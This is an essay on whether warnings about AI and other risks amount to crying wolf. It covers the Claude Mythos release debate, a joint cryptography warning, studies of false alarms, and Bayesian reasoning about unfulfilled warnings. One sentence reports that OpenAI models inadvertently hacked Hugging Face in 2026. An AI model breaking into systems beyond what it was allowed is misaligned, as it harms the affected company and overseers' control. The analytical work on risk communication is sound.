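In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted users. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable refuses many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry or passes them to an older model. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, saw this as proof that the warning had been a sales technique, which he summarized as "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." He pointed out that the world had not ended, that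 Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the announcement, and that some of the same people had written the GPT-2 announcement.

The rise in valuation is weak evidence of hype. A warning that a model can break into almost anything also implies that the model is very capable, so investors who believed it would pay more for Anthropic whether the warning was sincere or cynical. Anthropic and OpenAI do have a financial motive to exaggerate, though. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that both companies were hoping to sell shares to the public soon, in what could be record-breaking offerings, and that OpenAI would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its own new model, Astra, to trusted testers. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is false.

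Anthropic had said in April that it would develop safeguards and then make models of this kind widely available, so the June release was not an admission that it had invented the danger. It also kept the version without the strict safeguards restricted. Marcus dismissed the safeguards as something Anthropic had "tacked" on. Whether they can stop a determined attacker is a fair question, but it is separate from whether Anthropic's original claim was true.

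The main argument for delaying Mythos's release is that defenders used the time to find flaws in their own systems. Between April and June, about 150 organisations with access to Mythos reported more than 10,000 critical flaws, according to TechSpot. That count includes flaws that nobody had yet repaired and some that attackers might never have found. But repairs last after the delay ends, so even two months could do lasting good. Nothing comparable happened during the nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2.

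A later incident also makes it hard to argue that the danger was only hype. In July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This shows that AI systems of that generation could break into a real company, though it doesn't confirm what Anthropic had said about criminals using Mythos, because the hack was an accident and involved another company's models.

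### A warning with the details left out

Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes two new attacks openly because neither affected any system in use. Other cryptographers could therefore check them.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint warning about findings that nobody could check in this way. According to the statement (Anthropic, 2026), each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government, and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official US "post-quantum"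 standards, designed to resist future quantum computers. They urged everyone to switch to those standards sooner, and moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The statement was partly an attempt to calm people down. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusing announcements. On Monday, Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers said was not practical. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency called for the switch to be sped up immediately, while a second official statement that day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin plunged, and an official said that people did not have to hoard food.

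Neither the companies nor the government had named the affected algorithms or said whether the findings weakened them or broke them completely. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, thinks this silence encouraged the rumours, including claims that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Naming the algorithms would have helped defenders decide what to replace first, but also shown attackers where to look. Publishing the methods would be worse, and irreversible.

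Outsiders have some indirect evidence. Two competing companies report finding weaknesses independently, the government acted on what they told it, and both companies are paying to replace their own systems early. These facts make it unlikely that the companies invented the problem, but outsiders can infer little from them about how serious it is.

Following the advice would add fairly little work even if the danger turned out to be small. Many organisations were going to adopt the new standards eventually because of quantum computers, so acting on a false alarm would mostly mean doing necessary work sooner. But hurried changes can cause faults, as some of the Y2K repairs did.

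### Comparing the three cases

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Cryptography (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence shown at the time | Sample texts and test scores, but little on misuse | Thousands of reported flaws, with some examples published | None in public |
| Cost of holding back | Researchers waited up to nine months for the full model | Most defenders had no access, and one company chose who did | Defenders don't know what to replace first, and rumours spread |
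| Could outsiders check? | Only partly, until others replicated the model | They could confirm individual flaws, but few could test the model | No, though the US government knows of the findings |
| What people could do with the time | Study the model and discuss rules | Repair flaws | Switch to newer standards |

The cryptography warning is the hardest of the three for the public to check, but it also has the best reason for secrecy. OpenAI had a much weaker reason in 2019, because it could have published experiments on phishing or impersonation without releasing the model. The Mythos case falls in between, because Anthropic could publish a flaw once the maintainers had repaired it, so the public could check more of its evidence as the danger passed.

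Independent reviewers could make such claims easier to trust without making the secrets public. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a model. Testers chosen by the board could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. A similar group of cryptographers could examine the December findings in confidence and report only how serious they are. Zhang suggested a simpler safeguard in 2019, accepting a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date. A fixed date would suit a model like GPT-2 better than a flaw in cryptography, where the safe time to publish depends on how quickly everyone else replaces their systems.

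## Do people stop listening after false alarms?

False alarms probably make some people less responsive to the next warning, but the effect is usually modest and some large studies have not found it. The evidence comes from tornadoes, floods, air raids and laboratory experiments. None of it concerns new technologies, where warnings are much rarer and people can seldom check them against the outcome.

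Under the cost-loss rule, some warnings are too unreliable to act on, so a weaker response is not always a mistake. The cry-wolf effect does harm when people ignore warnings that are still worth heeding. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites experiments in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. Someone who did this with warnings that are right a quarter of the time would ignore three in four, even if the precaution cost only 1% of the loss and every warning was therefore worth heeding.

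### Electric shocks and icy roads

In some of the best-known early experiments, described in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect a painful electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time, which Breznitz took to mean that the threat had lost credibility. But he measured fear rather than action, and someone who is less afraid of a tornado siren may still take shelter.

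LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied decisions instead. Students managed a town's roads over imaginary winter nights, and a computer aid advised them whether to spread salt. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports that the game lasted 60 nights, 18 of them freezing. Salting cost USD 1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost USD 5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%.

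LeClerc varied how likely a freeze had to be before the aid advised salting, and showed some students the probability of a freeze along with the advice. The table shows average costs per night, calculated from the probability of a freeze so that luck does not affect them.

| Aid advises salting at | Nights with that advice | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed | Cost with advice alone (USD) | Cost with advice and probability (USD) |
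|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 1,084 | 1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 1,050 | 991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 1,033 | 994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 1,042 | 997 |

The cry-wolf effect was modest. Among the 354 students in the analysis, average trust in the forecasts rose from 2.33 out of 6 with the most false alarms to 2.76 with the fewest, a little under half a standard deviation. But students did not follow the advice most closely where they trusted the forecasts most. At the 40% threshold, their decisions matched the advice no more often than those of students who had never seen it would have by chance. LeClerc suspects that the missed freezes discouraged them from following it.

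Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. But adding the probability to the 20% advice made students more likely to follow it and cut their average cost by USD 59 a night. That was nearly half the gap in cost between these students and someone who followed the advice perfectly.

In *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests*, the Society for Risk Analysis announced the experiment as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring warnings. This overstates the result. Students did worst when the aid advised salting on 56 of 60 nights, so its advice was almost useless for telling nights apart. The false alarm ratio also varied only between 53% and 68%, so the experiment could not show what happens when nearly every warning is wrong.

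Stating a probability can also discourage people from acting. In earlier versions of the game, salting was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was about 17% or more. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. They may have thought a one-in-five chance was too small to act on.

LeClerc therefore tried telling students how much greater the odds of a freeze were than on a typical winter night, as doctors do when they say that smoking makes lung cancer several times more likely. In an experiment with 286 students, this led to worse decisions on ordinary nights than stating the probability did.

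### Tornado deaths

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 to see whether casualties were higher in places with more false alarms. After controlling for other influences, they found that a false alarm ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Trainor and colleagues attribute an increase of 29% to 40% to Simmons and Sutter, but the 2009 paper gives the lower figures.

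In *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* (2010), the same economists, Sutter and Simmons, later estimated the increase at 10% for deaths and 9% for injuries. They used the false-alarm ratio for the state's warnings over the previous 12 months, for which one standard deviation was 11.7 percentage points. An increase of that size from the national ratio of 74% would raise the number of false alarms per hit from about three to about six. Tornadoes killed an average of 59 people a year between 1996 and 2006, so roughly doubling the false alarms might have caused about six more deaths a year.

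This is the most worrying evidence for a cry-wolf effect because it concerns deaths rather than opinions. But casualty records do not show whether the victims heard a warning or chose to ignore it. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the economists could not measure, such as how many homes have a cellar.

Deaths are also concentrated in very few storms. In the 2010 analysis, 41 of almost 21,000 tornadoes accounted for half the deaths. In the same analysis, warnings issued more than 15 minutes ahead appeared to lead to more deaths than no warning at all. Sutter and Simmons thought this was probably an anomaly caused by a handful of very deadly tornadoes that forecasters had warned about early. One of them killed 30 people in Saragosa, Texas, in 1987, despite 22 minutes' notice. Many residents watched Spanish-language television networks, which did not broadcast the warning.

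If a few storms can make early warnings look deadly, they could also distort the estimated effect of false alarms on deaths. The estimate for injuries is more reliable, because nearly 2,000 tornadoes injured someone and only 347 killed anyone. In the 2010 analysis, there were fewer injuries with a warning than without one, no matter how early the warning came, so the injury part of the model gives sensible results.

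The 2009 paper concludes that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms, because the two effects were about equally large. This conclusion applies only to modest changes from the service's existing practice. Warnings themselves save lives. In the 2010 analysis, a warning six to ten minutes ahead cut expected deaths by about half.

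### What people say they did

Surveys can ask people directly whether they responded to a warning. Three of them reached different conclusions:

| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues | Kyushu flood study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Tornadoes, across the US | Tornadoes, southeastern US | Floods, southern Japan |
| People surveyed | 804 | 4,162 | 997 |
| Where the actual false alarm ratio was higher | Less protective action | No clear difference | – |
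| Among people who thought the ratio was higher | No clear difference | More protective action | Less evacuation |
| Did people's impressions match the actual ratio? | No | No | No |

Trainor and colleagues telephoned people shortly after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. With each additional ten percentage points in a county's false alarm ratio, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds that they had taken shelter rather than done nothing were about 39% lower.

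These results are less certain than the sample of 804 suggests. Everyone surveyed about the same event lived in the same county, so there were at most 17 different false alarm ratios to compare. Anything else that differed between those counties could have produced the pattern. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" in interpreting it.

Lim and colleagues used four online surveys carried out in 12 southeastern states in 2016 and found no clear link between the county's ratio and whether people said they had acted. Imprecision alone doesn't explain this, because their margins of error allow for a fall of at most about 6% in the odds of acting for each ten points on the ratio, compared with 18% in the earlier survey.

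The ratios could still have hidden a real effect, because they were rough measures of what people had experienced. They covered five years, in which the average respondent's county had only about 13 tornado warnings. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been a false alarm. With so few warnings, chance strongly affects the ratio, which makes any link with behaviour harder to detect.

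People underestimated how often warnings were wrong. In the southeastern states, they put the false alarm ratio at 36% to 39% on average, when it was about 88%. In the national survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false alarms. One likely reason is that the weather service broadcasts warnings widely but has no routine way of telling the public afterwards that no tornado touched down.

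Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. So were people who thought warnings were more accurate, which makes the first result hard to interpret. People who pay close attention to the weather may both take shelter more often and notice more of the false alarms. If so, believing that false alarms are common did not cause them to take shelter.

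The Kyushu study found the opposite. According to a summary of *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. The effect was weaker among those who felt positive about false alarms, for instance because they were glad the flood had not come. These people may find it easier to see a needless evacuation as useful practice.

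Americans in Lim and colleagues' survey also reported more relief than annoyance when a tornado warning came to nothing. They felt much more relief and gratitude than they had during the warning, but no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. But it is easy to give the responsible answer in a survey. Among people who had taken no action in a past tornado, 21% said earlier experience had suggested they were not in danger, which could well be a cry-wolf effect.

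Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are unsure whether to issue a tornado warning to issue it. Their results give this advice some support, but cannot rule out that people respond slightly less to warnings after false alarms. The casualty records suggest that a small drop in response could lead to deaths.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

After the Russian invasion, developers worked with the Ukrainian government on a phone app that warns civilians of attacks. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) studied more than 3,000 of the app's alerts using location data from 17 million mobile devices, which covered about 60% of the connected population. This let them see how people moved after an alert rather than rely on what people remembered.

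People quickly sought shelter after an alert, but their response weakened over time. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that this response prevented 35% to 45% of civilian casualties. A further 8% to 15% of the casualties in later periods could have been avoided if people had kept responding as strongly as before.

Van Dijcke and colleagues conclude that a change in how reliable people thought the alerts were cannot explain the decline, even though no missile lands near most of the people who receive any one alert. Better adaptation, such as staying close to a shelter so that an alert requires less movement, cannot explain it either. The response was weakest when people had been living under a state of emergency for a long time, which looks more like fatigue, or people growing used to danger, than a loss of trust. After months of broken sleep, people may stay in bed even if they believe every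 alert.

Distrust and fatigue have different remedies. More accurate alerts would help people who no longer trust them, but would do less for people who believe the alerts and are too tired to act on them. Van Dijcke and colleagues found that government messages reminding people of the risk could strengthen their response.

Phone data cannot fully separate these explanations, because it shows where people went but not what they believed. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response to SMS* reports that the first evacuation messages in one disaster led to an 80% drop in phone connections within an hour and a half, and that later messages had less effect. But many of the people willing to leave had presumably already gone, so the weaker response doesn't necessarily show that people had stopped listening.

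### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a false alarm. Residents may regard a warning as correct if they saw a tornado pass just outside the warned area, or if their neighbours lost their roofs in a storm that nobody could confirm as a tornado, even though the weather service counts the warning as a false alarm. If many official false alarms seem like near misses to residents, a high false alarm ratio need not damage trust. Some people also count siren tests as false alarms, although the official ratio excludes them.

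The researchers also measured the ratio over different areas and periods. Sutter and Simmons used a state's warnings over the previous year, Trainor and colleagues used a county's over about three years, and Lim and colleagues used a county's over five. The longer averages could miss the effect if people mainly remember recent warnings, while the shorter ones cover fewer storms and so could exaggerate it by chance.

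What people intend to do is a poor measure of what they actually do. The southeastern survey asked about both. When asked about future warnings, people could easily imagine themselves behaving well, and their answers about past action relied on memory, which may be unreliable years after a tornado. Trainor and colleagues called people within about a month, so the answers they got about past action are probably more accurate, though they sampled few counties.

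Regions differ too. The southeastern US has many short-lived, weak tornadoes, and people there may feel a warning was justified if strong wind follows, even without a tornado. Some precautions are also more burdensome than others. Going into a hallway during a tornado warning takes a few minutes, but leaving home before a flood takes much longer. People have more reason to consider the chance of a false alarm when responding is harder, which could explain why distrust mattered in Kyushu.

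Most puzzling, people in Trainor and colleagues' survey did not know how often local warnings were false alarms, yet they acted less where a larger share were false. They may have learned from experience without being able to state the rate. LeClerc notes that people tend to give rare events less weight when they learn about them through repeated experience than when they are told the odds. But the counties with more frequent false alarms may have differed in other ways that explain the result.

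The casualty records and Trainor and colleagues' survey make it more likely than not that frequent false alarms weaken people's response to tornado warnings. The effect is probably small, because a strong one should have shown up in a survey as large as Lim and colleagues'. None of these studies followed the same people through a series of real warnings, which would be the best way to settle the question.

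### From tornadoes to technologies

The people in these studies had usually received many similar warnings from one source. The students saw 15 to 56 recommendations to salt the roads in one session, and Ukrainians received alerts for months. A government may hear only a few serious warnings about new technologies in a decade, each about a different danger and from a different group of experts. It has much less chance to learn that such warnings are usually wrong, so the cry-wolf effect could be weaker.

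The effect could also be stronger, because when warnings are rare, one famous failure may affect how people judge all the others, as when critics use Y2K to dismiss climate warnings. None of these studies tested whether a false alarm from one expert damages trust in another.

It is also seldom clear whether a warning about a technology was false, whereas the students learned each morning whether the road had frozen. If experts still disagree about which warnings about a new technology were false, nobody can calculate the actual false alarm ratio. People must then respond to their impression of the record, which newspapers and opponents of the warning help to form. The Kyushu results suggest that this impression can affect their response even when it is wrong, although the southeastern survey does not support that idea.

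These warnings often go to officials rather than the public. Officials can ask for evidence, compare advisers and order a small precaution while they wait, none of which a family can do during a tornado warning. They may also fear the embarrassment of overreacting more than they distrust the warner. The surveys and phone data provide little evidence about officials, and the best evidence is historical. For instance, the WHO kept declaring emergencies after critics accused it of exaggerating the 2009 pandemic.

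Officials' belief in the cry-wolf effect may do harm even where the effect is weak. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, points out that agencies may delay warning about a flood or bushfire, or play down its severity, because they worry the public will tire of warnings.

The finding that probabilities help may not apply to the most serious technological risks. The students saw chances of a freeze between 8% and 51%, and they sometimes did too little even when the chance was about 20%. Warnings of catastrophe often involve much smaller probabilities. An official who hears "2%" may feel reassured, although a 2% chance justifies any precaution that costs less than a fiftieth of the loss it would prevent.

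## How much should past false alarms count against a new warning?

Past false alarms should reduce trust in a new warning only as far as they conflict with the probabilities the warner gave. Ten failed warnings of a 5% chance of disaster are very little reason for doubt, but ten of a 50% chance are strong evidence that the warner exaggerates. Many famous failed warnings are hard to use as evidence because they included no probability or came from people unconnected with the current warner. People worried about AI have made few dated predictions of catastrophe that have failed, though some have made other mistakes that lend support to the charge of crying wolf.

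### A 5% chance of wolf

Kat Woods retells Aesop's fable in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*. When her boy warns of a 5% chance of a wolf, the villagers come running, find nothing and decide that he is an alarmist. The next day only some come. On the third day nobody does, and a wolf eats them all. Woods concludes that people should expect many false alarms before an unlikely catastrophe and should not "over-update" when a warning is followed by nothing.

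The table shows how often a run of independent warnings would all go unfulfilled.

| Real chance of disaster each time | Ten warnings all unfulfilled | Fifty warnings all unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 11% | about 1 in 70,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 1,000 | practically never |

How much false alarms should count against a new warning depends on the probability given in the earlier ones. Suppose the boy who cried wolf had put the chance of a wolf at 5% each time. The villagers gave up on him after two false alarms, but if his estimate was exactly right, two warnings in a row would both be false 90% of the time. Even ten false alarms in a row would be only about 1.6 times as likely if the real chance was 0.5% as if it was 5%, and it would take about 50 to favour the lower figure by ten to one. But if he had said 50% each time, ten false alarms would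 favour a real chance of 5% over his own figure by about 600 to one.

Suppose a villager initially thinks the boy's estimate of 5% and a sceptic's 0.5% are equally likely to be right. The villager should then expect a wolf at the first call with a probability of 2.75%, the average of the two. That probability falls to about 2.2% after ten false alarms and 0.9% after 50. If the loss from answering a call is 1% of the loss from a wolf, the villager should keep coming until there have been 45 false alarms in a row. A single real wolf would favour the boy's estimate by ten to one, enough to offset about 50 false alarms.

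False alarms therefore matter because they lower the estimated probability of the danger. They don't change how burdensome the precaution is or how large the loss could be. Katja Grace's figure of up to 99 false alarms per wolf also depends on about one call in a hundred being real, and the boy's record is evidence of how often his calls are real.

Woods's story makes her point look stronger than it is, because the wolf comes on the third call. If the chance of a wolf were 5% at each call, the chance of one in three calls would be only 14%. She also gives H1N1 as an example of a disease that might have become a pandemic but did not. In fact it caused a pandemic in 2009, though a much milder one than many people had feared.

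The calculation assumes that the warnings are independent. If someone says in ten interviews that there is a 5% chance of war by 2030, and no war happens by then, that counts as one unfulfilled warning rather than ten.

### Warnings that cannot fail

Someone with poor judgement can keep a clean record by saying only that a wolf could come one day, because no quiet night counts against that claim. Such a record deserves no credit, and the person may have left out numbers and dates to avoid embarrassment later. A boy who has given 100 warnings at 5%, and seen about five of them come true, has shown that his 5% estimates are about right.

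A warning without a date can still be honest. An engineer may know that a dam is cracked without knowing when it will burst. But listeners then have to judge the evidence about the crack, because they can't learn much from the engineer's record of undated warnings.

One of Woods's readers described a different boy, who shouts that there is a wolf whenever he thinks the chance is at least 5%. The reader thought villagers would understandably ignore him, as people ignore oversensitive car alarms. His calls might still be worth answering if the precaution takes little effort, but nobody could tell his 5% warnings from his 90% ones. The same confusion arises when a journalist reports a 5% warning as a prediction of disaster, so anyone who wants to judge a warner's record fairly has to check what the warner originally said.

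### Whose record counts?

The most relevant record is that of the person giving the warning, but few people give even ten serious warnings in a lifetime. Looking at everyone in the same field, or at every past fear about technology, provides more cases. These cases are less relevant because the people involved had different evidence and standards, so one person's false alarms should count less against someone else's warning than against their own.

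Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Heavily publicised warnings were no more likely to be false than others.

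The source of a warning is therefore a better guide to whether it is right than the fact that it concerns a new technology. But this is only a tendency. Rachel Carson, whose warnings about the pesticide DDT helped start the modern environmental movement, wrote as a journalist and citizen, outside any research institution. All 31 cases had also become public controversies, and warnings that attracted no attention may have been right more or less often.

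### Two attempts to check the record

The study of 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner later summarised first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They sorted the cases as follows:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Science still unsettled | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
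| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Regulation would have created or increased another risk | 6 |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 |

The cases came mostly from books by critics of regulation, who had picked them as examples of needless alarm. If 28 of the 88 were real, the critics' own record of identifying false alarms was poor. Their supposed false alarms included acid rain, the hole in the ozone layer and lung cancer from secondhand smoke.

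Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria could make even a non-existent risk count as "real". He said the researchers had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and had taken an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that genuine regulatory false positives are rare. Their list of real risks includes some surprising entries, such as the flavouring monosodium glutamate.

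If all 11 alarms that led to no regulation were unfounded, there would be 15 false alarms in the ordinary sense, not four. The low number may also reflect how much evidence regulators demand before they act, which is a poor guide to how often the people who warn them are right. Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false positives are not a reasonable argument against precaution. This goes too far, because a sample of disputed cases cannot show how often precaution would fail if governments used it more.

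A second study, *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021), gives a much worse picture of people who issue warnings. It examined 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed and none of those 48 had come true, according to a Carnegie Mellon University press release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). About 43% of the 79 predictions mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Even if each of the 48 had only an independent 5% chance of coming true, all of them would fail only about 9% of the time. Forecasters who had claimed near certainty, as the biologist Paul Ehrlich did, were clearly overconfident.

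The 48 failures are not independent tests, though, because some people repeated a prediction with a new date after the old one had passed. Some warnings were also conditional. Prince Charles, for example, warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted. If that means collapse would become impossible to prevent by the deadline, there might be nothing to see when the deadline passed.

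The predictions made before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and the later ones put it 21 years away. Climate damage builds up over time, so if the early forecasters had been right, the later ones should have expected much less time. A steady expected wait would make sense for a danger that has the same chance of striking every year, such as an asteroid.

These failures are weak evidence against climate science itself. Fischbeck thinks the mistake often comes in predicting how a physical change, such as a rise in sea level, will affect people, who can adapt. Scientists also mentioned uncertainty more often, in 81% of their predictions compared with less than half for non-scientists. Predictions that mentioned uncertainty had fewer web search results, so the warnings people remember are probably worse than the full set.

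The share of warnings that came true was 58%, at least 32% or zero, depending on the study. Critics and defenders of a new warning can get almost any answer by choosing which past warnings to compare it with, so they should have to explain why those cases resemble the new one.

### Why survivors have never seen an extinction warning come true

Nobody would survive human extinction to look back on it. Anyone who checks past warnings of extinction will therefore find that none came true, even if the danger was great and people were lucky.

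Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record leads people to underestimate how often catastrophes that could wipe out humanity happen. In one of their examples, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Each period therefore has a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive. Survivors would find an eruption in only about one period in 11, so the real rate would be 5.5 times the rate they observed.

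Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this ignores how unlikely survival would be if eruptions were common. If the chance of an eruption in each period was 50%, humanity would have only a 0.25% chance of surviving ten periods. Long survival is therefore evidence that eruptions are rare, and this cancels out the bias. Suppose people find exactly one eruption in 11 periods. That history, including their survival, is about 70 times more likely if the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11 than if it is 1 in 2.

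Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She could have observed a dead planet, so nobody would object if she took humanity's survival as a sign that the risk was low. People on Earth have the same facts about eruptions, and it is hard to see why they should reach a different conclusion just because they live there. His argument relies on a disputed principle about how people should reason when the number of observers depends on chance, but it is more convincing than the claim that survival is no evidence.

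Unfulfilled warnings of extinction therefore count just as much as other unfulfilled warnings. Surviving ten of them favours a 0.5% risk per warning over a 5% risk by the same 1.6 to one. But people who warn of other disasters can regain their credibility when one happens, whereas nobody would be left to acknowledge that a warning of extinction had been correct.

Long survival is also much better evidence about old dangers than new ones. Thomas discusses an estimate based on the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed. Surviving that long strongly suggests that natural extinction risks are low, but it provides almost no evidence about the risk from a technology invented ten years ago.

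### Have people worried about AI cried wolf?

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said at a conference in December 2024 that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says that all the earlier fears were mistaken.

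Lewis's examples include a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine, and claims in the early 1970s that the Earth could not support four billion people. It now supports more than eight billion. A weaker example is a commentator's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. Lewis counts this as a failure because COVID-19 killed seven million people in three years. But the pandemic probably killed about 15 million by the end of 2021, so the warning was much closer to being right than he suggests.

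Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear war, which he regards as a real threat to civilisation even though a global nuclear war has never happened either. If he is right about that danger, a feared catastrophe can't be dismissed just because it hasn't occurred.

The broadest version of the charge is that people have always expected new technology to end the world. A venture capitalist gave trains and electricity as examples, but one writer sympathetic to AI safety looked for fears that either would end the world and found none. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared electrocution by overhead wires, but these were fears of local harm. Some members of the public did expect the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, to create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists firmly rejected that idea, whereas some of the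 most cited AI researchers share the worry about AI.

The same writer then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had turned out false, and received none that qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the writer's followers already agreed with them about AI. The search was around the end of 2024, so it does not cover later warnings. The result is weak evidence that there were no failed predictions, but it does suggest that they were less common than critics implied.

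It turned up some lesser mistakes. In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models that it thought might threaten humanity's existence if they went badly wrong. The rules covered models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, and companies had already released such models without disaster. StopAI, a protest group, had reportedly claimed that any model above the same level risked causing extinction, and demanded that companies delete them. The writer could not confirm this, but considered it the clearest case of crying wolf. People also cited GPT-2 as a false alarm, although OpenAI had feared spam and disinformation rather than the end of the world.

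The writer is right that a call for regulation is not a prediction, since a small chance of disaster can justify a rule. But a proposal does imply a view of how large the risk is. Deleting every large model would be extremely expensive, so anyone who demands it must think the danger is considerable, and years of harmless use should count against that view.

Roose's point about harmless releases depends on what people had expected of those systems. Suppose companies have released 20 important models. Someone who gave each a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe should have expected about a 1% chance of seeing none. Someone who gave each a 0.1% chance, and was mainly worried about much more capable systems, should have expected a 98% chance. The absence of catastrophes is strong evidence against the first person's estimate and almost none against the second's.

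Some warnings cannot yet be counted as false alarms. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction from AI, has repeatedly refused to give a date. This makes his warning harder to test, and his record of undated warnings is no reason to trust him more.

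The sympathetic writer thinks it will be fair to say that the AI safety movement cried wolf if no AI capable of taking power from humanity has appeared within ten years, by about 2035. That deadline would test predictions of how soon such systems arrive, not of how dangerous they are. One reader put the chance of disaster at about 90% if AI surpasses people. If AI does surpass people and no disaster follows, that will count against the reader's estimate, because someone who had said 10% would have given that outcome about nine times the probability the reader did.

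## What pushes warners to warn too much or too little?

Experts have reason to warn too little when others would blame them for a false alarm but not for keeping quiet, and too much when others would blame them more for a miss than for a false alarm. Surveys support the first claim, at least for imagined situations. The US intelligence record gives some support to the second, although blame explains only part of the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

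Suppose a warner would lose A, in reputation or income, after a false alarm and M after staying silent before a disaster. If the probability of disaster is p, warning serves the warner's own interests when pM > (1 − p)A, or p > A/(A + M). If the two losses are equal, this threshold is 50%, even if society would gain from a warning at 1%. The threshold falls to 1% only if the warner would lose 99 times as much from silence as from a false alarm. An academic who hasn't been asked about a danger risks little by saying nothing, whereas an official whose job is to warn could lose that job after a miss. The calculation leaves out conscience, which leads many people to warn even when doing so harms their own interests.

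### Why people keep quiet

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. The studies found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but large risks because they expect others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting money if nothing happens.

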